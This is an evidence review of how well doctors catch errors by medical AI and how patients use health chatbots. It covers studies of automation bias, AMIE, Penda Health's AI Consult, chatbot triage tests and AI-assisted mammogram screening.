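*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of whether AI predictions and explanations helped 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding an explanation, which marked the parts of the image that influenced the prediction, raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The results are fairly consistent with those of the 457-clinician study. Explanations can help a little when the AI is right, but reviewers cannot count on them to reveal that it is wrong.

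### Do warnings help?

A general warning that AI makes mistakes seems to help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify pictures of tissue for an invented disease, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its errors less than those told that it was right 80% of the time, which is equivalent. In the second, a general message about error and bias also helped. But in the third, people with the warning and the AI still made more errors than people without the AI. The participants were pretending to be clinicians, and the task was simple enough to do well without help, so doctors with difficult cases might respond differently.

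A warning about a specific case gives the reviewer more information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score based on ratings from three other language models, shown with a green, amber or red light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others. In the trial in Pakistan, planted errors had lowered the same kind of score by 14 points, so if the two trials are comparable, the warnings and accuracy information recovered roughly half of the loss.

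It's unclear how much of this would carry over to real errors. The researchers planted the mistakes, and other models may easily spot a mistake inserted into an otherwise good answer. A case misleading enough to fool ChatGPT may also fool the other three models, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark score.

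Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Showing probabilities is not enough on its own, because the junior trainees in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study saw an exact percentage for cancer risk and were still badly misled when it was wrong.

### Judging first, or not seeing the suggestion

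Another proposal is for reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the AI's. This should make it harder for a wrong suggestion to sway them, but it may also make them less open to a right one. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, recording an opinion first could cause more errors than it prevents.

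The neurosurgeons are a partial counterexample, because they read the scans without AI before they worked with its predictions, and their accuracy still rose by about five points. It is plausible that professionals catch more wrong outputs when they judge first, but this is based more on reasoning about how people think than on a measured rise in the catch rate.

A service can also hide suggestions that are likely to be wrong. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined this with chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Doctors were more accurate than the AI on the X-rays it was unsure about, and the AI was often more accurate where the doctors were unsure. Having the AI read first and send its uncertain cases to doctors gave better results than using the AI or doctors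 alone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a study in which withholding some recommendations reduced automation bias.

However, an AI can withhold only the errors that it flags as uncertain. In the later study by Jabbour and colleagues, hiding wrong predictions did not reduce missed treatments.

### Which errors are hardest to see?

Omissions are probably the hardest AI errors to catch. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI had missed, leaving nothing marked, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that eye-tracking showed them looking at these cases less often and more briefly when they had the AI. The experiment was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors,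 but a drop of 32 points is hard to dismiss.

A reviewer who understands the finding can still miss a mistake about urgency. Wrong risk estimates hurt the junior trainees' recommendations for what to do next (down 32 points) more than their BI-RADS ratings (down 19 points). When the AI gave a low risk for a cancer, they chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when its estimate was reasonable. The study didn't involve patient messages, but a doctor checking a drafted reply could make the same mistake by agreeing that a lump needs attention and overlooking that the draft says to wait three months.

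An invented fact should be easier to catch because the reviewer can compare it with the patient's record, but this depends on whether the record is at hand and how long the comparison takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Reviewers can also miss a false detail because the conclusion looks right. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists accepted 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with faulty step-by-step reasoning. Accepting a correct diagnosis does the patient no immediate harm, but a false statement that enters the record can mislead the next doctor.

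This ranking is tentative because the experiments measured different tasks. Vicente and Matute compared false alarms with missed cases in the same task and found no significant difference in how often people followed them. But a reviewer has to check for the three kinds of error in different ways. If Ruth's AI invents a statement that she has not been outdoors, her doctor can find the mistake by comparing the draft with the conversation. If it gives the right diagnosis but tells her to wait a month, the doctor has to check the timing separately. If it leaves out the camping trip, nothing in the draft looks wrong, and the doctor can find the omission only by reading the conversation.

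## Is a professional with AI more accurate than the AI alone?

Experiments with planted errors measure how often professionals correct a wrong AI output. They don't show whether a professional with an AI is more accurate than the AI alone, because the professional may also change correct answers to wrong ones. Researchers can test this by comparing the AI's own answers with the final ones. In medicine, studies that make this comparison tend to find that doctors with an AI do at least as well as doctors without one, but seldom better than the AI alone.

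### Doctors' edits to an AI's notes

The most direct test is the g-AMIE study, in which Vedadi and colleagues compared the AI's notes before and after a doctor had edited them. g-AMIE takes a patient's history in three stages. It first asks broad questions, updating a summary of the patient before each one. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the conversation, invites corrections and explains that a doctor will see the transcript.

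A second program checks each reply for individual medical advice and makes up to three attempts to remove any it finds. Telling the first program not to give such advice would not be enough, because worried patients press for answers and an AI built to be helpful may provide them. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but said it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. Raters found no advice at all in 90% of its consultations and nothing that was definitely individual advice in the rest.

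Actors played each of 60 scripted patients three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (both often work under a doctor's supervision). Like the AI, the clinicians took a history without giving advice, then wrote a note and a draft message. Twenty primary care doctors with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had written them. Other doctors, who were given the correct diagnoses, then rated the notes.

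| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |

The reviewers edited g-AMIE's drafts despite the high acceptance rate. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit its message in only 55% of cases. Their edits to its notes improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and didn't change its quality in the other 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would occur about one time in 20, so chance is a possible but weak explanation.

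The same reviewers tended to improve the human clinicians' diagnoses, as we would expect from the break-even error rate when drafts are weaker. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean, since notes that start with very high ratings have more room to fall than to rise.

The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented in its notes, which they could check against the transcript, and they improved its plans for follow-up. But they tended to make its choice of tests worse. They also shortened its long notes, often by cutting the reasons for the diagnosis. That may have lowered some notes' ratings without making any difference to a patient.

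The reviewers were at a disadvantage because they had no training in the task, the consultations were typed, and the patients were actors following scripts. Reviewers couldn't simply ask the patient for more information, and in interviews they said they wanted more ways to contact patients and escalate cases. Review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full typed consultation did in an earlier study. But a doctor who has no more information than the AI does not reliably improve a good note by reviewing it.

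### AMIE in a real clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days beforehand. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

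Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. Of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis for 88 and ranked it first for 55. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors', without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

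AMIE had only what the patient had typed, while the doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record. Brodeur and colleagues think this explains the difference in the plans. Someone who can't look at a sore throat or check last month's blood test has to consider more diagnoses, and each extra one may require another test.

Many of the doctors had read AMIE's transcript or summary, and they reported having had the chance to do so in 44 of the 60 surveys they completed. The study is therefore closer to a comparison of an AI alone with doctors who had its help, an examination and the patient's record than to a comparison with doctors working without it. These gave the doctors no measurable advantage in diagnosis, though with 98 patients the study could easily have missed a modest one.

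The final diagnoses were also not fully independent of the AI. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the researchers relied on a clinician's judgement. The treating doctor may have seen AMIE's list by then, and if the list influenced the doctor, AMIE would look more accurate than it was. AMIE's accuracy was still high among the 46 patients with a confirming test, although somewhat lower than among the other 52.

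In the study, AMIE became more confident as conversations went on, but its confidence did not predict whether its diagnosis was right. A context-dependent rule that sent only its low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore have done little to single out the wrong diagnoses.

### What no stops in 100 conversations can show

A physician watched each of these conversations live by video call and had to stop it if there was an immediate concern that someone would be harmed, the AI caused serious distress, the conversation posed a risk of clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. None of the 100 conversations was stopped.

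A run of 100 conversations without a stop rules out very frequent problems but not rare ones. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, a run like this would still happen about one time in 20. The true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 3%, or 3,000 stops in a service with 100,000 conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations in a row without a stop.

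The result also applies only to patients like those in the study. The study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care, so it could not test how AMIE handles a real emergency. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer. They also knew a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from arguing with the AI or testing its limits.

A conversation can also contain an error without meeting any of the four criteria. The supervising physicians spoke up in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet. The physicians also spoke with every patient right after the chat, with instructions to correct any mistakes, and almost all of the patients saw a doctor within days. The study is good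 evidence that AMIE can talk to carefully selected patients under close supervision, but it can't show what would have happened if patients had received AMIE's answer and no follow-up.

### AI, doctors and the two together

Some AI systems now do much better than doctors on written cases. Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several language models that act as a panel of doctors, asking for information and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that it solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. But those physicians worked without colleagues or reference materials, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward 'Medical Superintelligence' in Healthcare* pointed out.

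These figures compare the AI with doctors working without it, so they don't measure what a reviewer would add. But they suggest how good a reviewer would have to be to improve on the AI. Suppose MAI-DxO gets 85% of such cases right, and a doctor reviewing its answers corrects 45.5% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 17.7% of the right ones, as the very experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment. The error rate would rise from 15% to about 23%. Reading mammograms is a different task, but a doctor who solves only about a fifth of such cases alone will often struggle to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

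In studies of doctors using a language model, the results depend on the task. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. A Stanford-led study tested decisions about what to do next for a patient, such as whether to biopsy a suspicious lump in the lung immediately. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, but not measurably better. These doctors made much better use of the chatbot's help than those in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

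K Health, an American virtual clinic, allows a similar comparison with real patients. Its chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and a clinician then reads the transcript, talks to the patient and decides. Zeltzer and colleagues compared the AI's initial recommendations with physicians' final ones in urgent care visits at a service K Health runs with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system. The AI combined several machine-learning models with fixed rules. Brodeur and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the AI's plans could be useful during intake.

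Comparisons made from records after the visit can be unfair to the doctor. Suppose the AI recommends a drug, but the patient mentions on video that it made her ill last year. If the doctor picks another drug without writing down why, someone rating the two choices later may prefer the AI's.

The most relevant pooled evidence is thin. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies published by June 2025. Where studies also tested the AI alone, adding a professional did not always improve on it. Two studies measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy, and their pooled results suggest that professionals with a language model are right 1.59 times as often as those without. But the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model makes professionals more or less accurate. On combined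 scores for diagnosis and treatment, also from two studies, professionals with a model did about five points better, but a new study's result would probably fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. The model improved the quality of documentation, though between 26% and 36% of the material still contained factual errors.

A much larger review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, especially on decision-making tasks. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, combining them improved results when the human was better alone and worsened them when the AI was. So if an AI is good enough to answer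 patients directly, professional review may make its answers worse.

### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check clinicians' decisions, rather than having clinicians check the AI's. Its clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor. Each time a clinician finishes part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, a tool called AI Consult sends the record so far to a language model, which rates it green, yellow or red. Green means no concerns, and yellow comes with a comment that the clinician can choose whether to read. A red comment appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision.

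The tool's timing mattered. In an early test, Penda ran the check only when a patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. The reported figures imply that clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Even an imperfect reviewer can help when errors are this common. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool, because the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Staff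 at Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model, carried out the research.

The randomised trial with 9,691 patients later found no clear benefit from adding AI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. So few treatments failed that the trial could have missed a small benefit, and the researchers estimate that a trial of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

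Expert reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But they were reading records, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to complete their records, so some of the improvement may come from better notes about the same care. Clinicians without the tool also identified slightly more patients at risk of type 2 diabetes.

Clinicians in the trial also left much good advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Having the AI review the clinician removes the danger that a tired reviewer approves whatever the AI has written, but if clinicians can overrule the AI, it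 will correct an error only when they accept its advice.

An AI reviewer can introduce errors too. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined harmful recommendations from such a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics. Harmful advice reached the final record in 67 visits, while in 118 visits the clinician and the AI together fully removed a risk that had been there before, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. By this count the tool did more good than harm, but the count treats all risks as equally serious.

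### What a doctor knows that the AI does not

Many doctors would reply that these tests leave out most of their work. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In a clinic, someone has to examine the patient, decide which findings matter and put them into words before the AI or anyone else can reason about them, whereas a written case starts with that work already done.

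WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that Njeri, a clinical officer at one of Penda's clinics, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. It was a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. But the AI could not have heard the sound itself, so in this case the clinician and the AI together probably did better than either would have done alone.

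The Boston study supports part of the doctors' reply. Doctors who could examine patients and read their records made more practical plans, which matters to a patient who has to pay for a scan or take a day off for a test. But these advantages made no measurable difference in diagnosis. Part of the doctors' lead may also be temporary, because Brodeur and colleagues expect AI systems to do better once they can read medical records and see the patient on video, although the systems still couldn't examine a sore abdomen by touch.

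The reply is strongest for a doctor who sees the patient, and much of it doesn't apply to one who only approves finished answers. If Ruth's doctor reads the conversation, looks at the photo and presses "approve", the doctor hasn't examined her and knows little that the AI doesn't. The g-AMIE reviewers were in much the same position. A doctor who phones Ruth, looks up her earlier visits or asks her to come in has new information, which is a better reason to expect an improvement than the doctor's qualifications alone.

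## What happens when patients decide for themselves whether to see a professional?

Under optional review, a doctor can phone Ruth or examine her calf only if she asks. In 2026 this arrangement has two main forms. Services such as Doctronic offer a paid visit with a doctor after the AI conversation, while users of general chatbots normally have to find a doctor elsewhere and explain what the chatbot told them.

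OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to Liu in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*. In January 2026 the company began rolling out ChatGPT Health, a version for such questions, and Google has offered some Fitbit users an AI health coach since October 2025. Xie, Liu and Liu point out in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* that clinicians see the output of these tools mainly when patients bring it to an appointment, so if Ruth believes the ringworm answer and stays at home, no professional will see that answer.

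### Skipped visits and unsafe advice

The most detailed figures come from a US survey of 5,660 adults, conducted between October and December 2025 by Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profit organisations. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that a quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Of those who had done so in the previous 30 days, 14% said they did not see a provider they would otherwise have seen because of the AI's advice. About 11% said the AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Most people used AI alongside ordinary care, and 84% of recent users still saw a provider, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026).

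Gallup estimates that 14 million adults skipped a visit. That is hard to reconcile with its other figures, because 14% of the 66 million adults who say they have used AI for health is about nine million. Gallup seems to have based its estimate on a larger group of users.

Neither percentage measures harm. People who skipped a visit include both those whose colds cleared up without one and those with untreated Lyme disease. The 11% covers only advice that patients found suspicious, so it would leave out Ruth, who doesn't know her advice is wrong, and it may include good advice that someone distrusted.

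KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March. It found that 32% had asked an AI chatbot about their health in the past year, and 16% had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care for a physical problem. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor, compared with 42% of those who asked about mental health. In its June poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

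### The Oxford trial

Researchers at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help people make these decisions. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. The participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

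| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), who ran the trial, report in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that participants often didn't know what information the model needed, while the models mixed good advice with bad and gave very different answers to slightly different questions. AAP's *Not a real doctor* describes two men who asked about the same kind of brain bleed. The AI urged one to get immediate help but told the other to rest in a quiet room.

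The gap of 60 percentage points in naming conditions has received the most attention, but choosing what to do matters more to a patient's health. The gap in choosing what to do was only about 12 points, because the models alone chose the right action little more than half the time, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong plan.

All three models date from 2024, and later models may give better advice and ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario. A person with a real headache can answer questions the script doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply carefully.

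### Testing ChatGPT Health and newer models

Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health in February 2026. They wrote 60 cases, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers presented every case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and insurance, and whether a friend played down the symptoms. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but recommended less urgent care than the physicians did in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. Its suicide-crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they would hurt themselves.

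The under-triage rate of 51.6% comes from 33 of 64 responses about only four cases, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). Two cases were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and a clinician who checked the replication did not agree that those patients had to go to an emergency department at once.

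Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the four cases to six leading models from early 2026, though not to ChatGPT Health. The original prompts made the models pick one of four letters, and the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models received the same rewritten messages but had to pick a letter.

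So the 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misses an emergency. Every miss in the free answers was a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and most of the answers about these four cases told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further condition applied, such as a high blood sugar reading. That may be sensible advice, but it leaves the patient to take the reading, interpret it and decide whether to go.

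*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ask for the information they need before giving advice. It revealed each patient's story in stages. When the right response was to ask a question before recommending any kind of care, the models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 16% of the cases that needed it, and Opus 4.7 in 20%.

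These results may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers limited each answer to about 225 words, which could cut off a question at the end, and another AI model classified the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. Still, the models' failure to ask questions is consistent with the Oxford trial, where people often left out information the model needed.

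In mental health, by contrast, chatbots mostly err by overstating urgency. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the models under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies (plausible range 2% to 16%), and that 97% of all their errors were advice that was too urgent. However, each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words, which is a lot to expect from someone in a crisis. The models reported high confidence in their answers to all 23 emergencies they missed, so, as with AMIE, their confidence would not have helped a service choose which cases to review.

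### The patient has to know when to ask

Optional review corrects an error only if the patient asks for a professional and the professional notices the error, so better reviewers do little good if most of the patients who need them don't ask. Suppose 30% of patients with a wrong answer ask for a doctor, and the doctor corrects half of the errors they review. Only 15% of all the errors are then corrected, and a doctor who caught every error they reviewed would raise that to 30%.

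Whether patients seek professional review also depends on what the AI told them. A patient whom the AI wrongly alarms has a reason to see a doctor, who can correct the mistake, although the visit was unnecessary, while a patient whom it wrongly reassures has no such reason. Optional review is therefore worst at catching false reassurance, which is the error most likely to delay treatment.

Patients could overcome this if they could tell good advice from bad, and many believe they can. In KFF's June poll, 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident that they could tell whether it was true. But patients and clinicians may judge these conversations differently. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults used a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment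 or discuss a health concern, and their ratings had no significant correlation with those of clinicians. The study was about preparing for visits, not spotting dangerous errors, but it suggests that patients' satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice.

### What a reviewer could repair from the transcript

Suppose a professional read every conversation, whether or not the patient asked. How much this would help depends on what went wrong.

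Missing information is the hardest problem for a reviewer to fix by reading a transcript. Ruth's doctor can notice that the AI never asked about travel, but has to contact her to learn the answer. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that interviewed Fitbit users about their symptoms, and compared its lists of possible diagnoses with lists that clinicians made from the same transcripts. In 517 cases where participants had reported a diagnosis from a provider, the AI's lists were significantly more likely than the clinicians' to include that diagnosis. The AI's advantage came from the conversations where the clinicians were unsure of their own diagnoses.

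The AI interviewer was more accurate when it asked more questions. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of it. The four that led the interview were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user guide the conversation. The underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was already old by 2026, so a chatbot doesn't need to be especially advanced to benefit from leading the interview. But the comparison includes only people who reported a diagnosis, and it doesn't show whether participants then made better decisions.

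False reassurance is easier to correct if the warning signs are in the transcript, because a careful reader could catch the mistake. In one of the Mount Sinai asthma cases, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that in the Oxford trial, the models often mentioned the right condition mid-conversation, but the final decision did not reflect it.

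A professional who reads the conversation could also discount a relative's opinion. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in borderline cases, the odds that ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation were almost 12 times as high when family or friends minimised the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The plausible range is about 4 to 37 times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The review also needs to be quick, because a doctor who reads the asthma conversation the next morning may be too late.

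A reviewer can correct needlessly alarming advice before the patient sees it if the message can safely wait. For example, the reviewer can change "see a doctor this week" to "wait and see" and save the patient a visit. But it would be dangerous to hold back "go to the emergency department now" until someone has approved it. If the service sends that message at once, the patient may already be in the waiting room by the time the reviewer disagrees.

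Patients can also misunderstand or ignore good advice, and a reviewer who checks only for correctness would still approve it. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user writes "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" and ChatGPT replies with advice to sit down, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, several possible causes and, at the very end, the questions it needed answered. None of this is obviously wrong, but a dizzy person could easily miss the next step. A professional acting as a mediator could reduce the reply to one instruction and two questions.

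### Compared with the care people would really get

The comparison so far has been with an available doctor, but many chatbot users don't have one. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* arguing that growing reliance on chatbots reflects poor access to care more than a preference for technology.

The surveys partly support this. Among recent users in the Gallup survey, 42% used AI because they wanted help outside normal hours, 16% because they couldn't access a provider and 14% because they couldn't pay for a visit. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% used it because they couldn't pay, compared with 2% in households earning at least $180,000. But the most common reasons were wanting quick answers and wanting more information, each given by 71%. So poor access explains why some people rely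 on chatbots, but probably not most.

For someone without a doctor, the Oxford control group is the fairer comparison, because its members used search engines and their own judgement. The 2024 chatbots did no better. Newer ones might, especially if they interview the patient properly, but another trial with real users would be needed to find out.

Whether unreviewed advice does more good than harm depends on how many users skip a doctor because of it and how many had no doctor to see. If two shares from the Gallup survey applied to 1,000 users and the groups didn't overlap, 140 would skip a doctor they would otherwise have seen, and 160 could not have reached one. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose people choose the right action 90% of the time with a doctor, 75% with a chatbot and 50% alone. The chatbot would then lead to 21 more wrong decisions in the first group and 40 fewer in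 the second, a net reduction of 19.

If people with a chatbot were right only 60% of the time, the first group would make 42 more wrong decisions and the second only 16 fewer. The two changes cancel out at about 69%. The rate that matters is for people using the AI, who did much worse in the Oxford trial than the AI did alone. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that the doctor is available in time. If the 140 people would have waited three weeks for an appointment, they lose less by skipping it.

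Mandatory review would protect the first group but could leave the second with nothing. It would also be very hard to provide on this scale. Spending one minute a week on each of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health would take about 96,000 professionals working full time. Offering a doctor as an option avoids that problem, but people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a visit may not be able to afford the optional one either.

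### Evidence on outcomes

There is much less evidence on what happens to patients afterwards. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of people's intentions and actual care after they used an AI symptom checker. Using the checker reduced their uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. This is encouraging, but more appropriate use of services does not necessarily mean better health.

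The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. The rates varied partly because the studies defined errors differently. No study reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. That doesn't rule out rare harms, just as AMIE's 100 conversations without a stop don't, and a patient who stays at home and gets worse may never report back.

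The review also shows that what patients do can differ from what they are advised to do. In a study by Judson and colleagues, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies had no emergency department visit in the next 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or not needed to go, but others may have ignored correct advice. A service cannot distinguish these cases unless it contacts its patients again.

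## Can screening programmes keep review for the riskier cases, or drop it?

In a screening programme, the organisers decide who checks each result, so patients like Ruth don't have to know when to ask for a check. Screening tests people without symptoms, nearly all of whom are healthy. In the UK, two radiologists read every mammogram even though fewer than 1% show signs of cancer, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report from the news agency Xinhua. The obvious way to save radiologists' time is to spend less of it on the mammograms least likely to show cancer.

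A large Swedish trial supports having one reader instead of two for most women's mammograms. The case for having no reader is weaker, although regulators and health bodies have accepted this for a few other tests.

### One reader instead of two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to two ways of reading their mammograms. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard in European programmes. In the other group, reading went as follows:

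1. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of all mammograms.
2. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to look at these marks only after reading the image themselves.
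4. For the riskiest 1% or so, the radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. A radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

The software produced no score for 0.7% of the mammograms in the AI group, and these went to two radiologists as usual.

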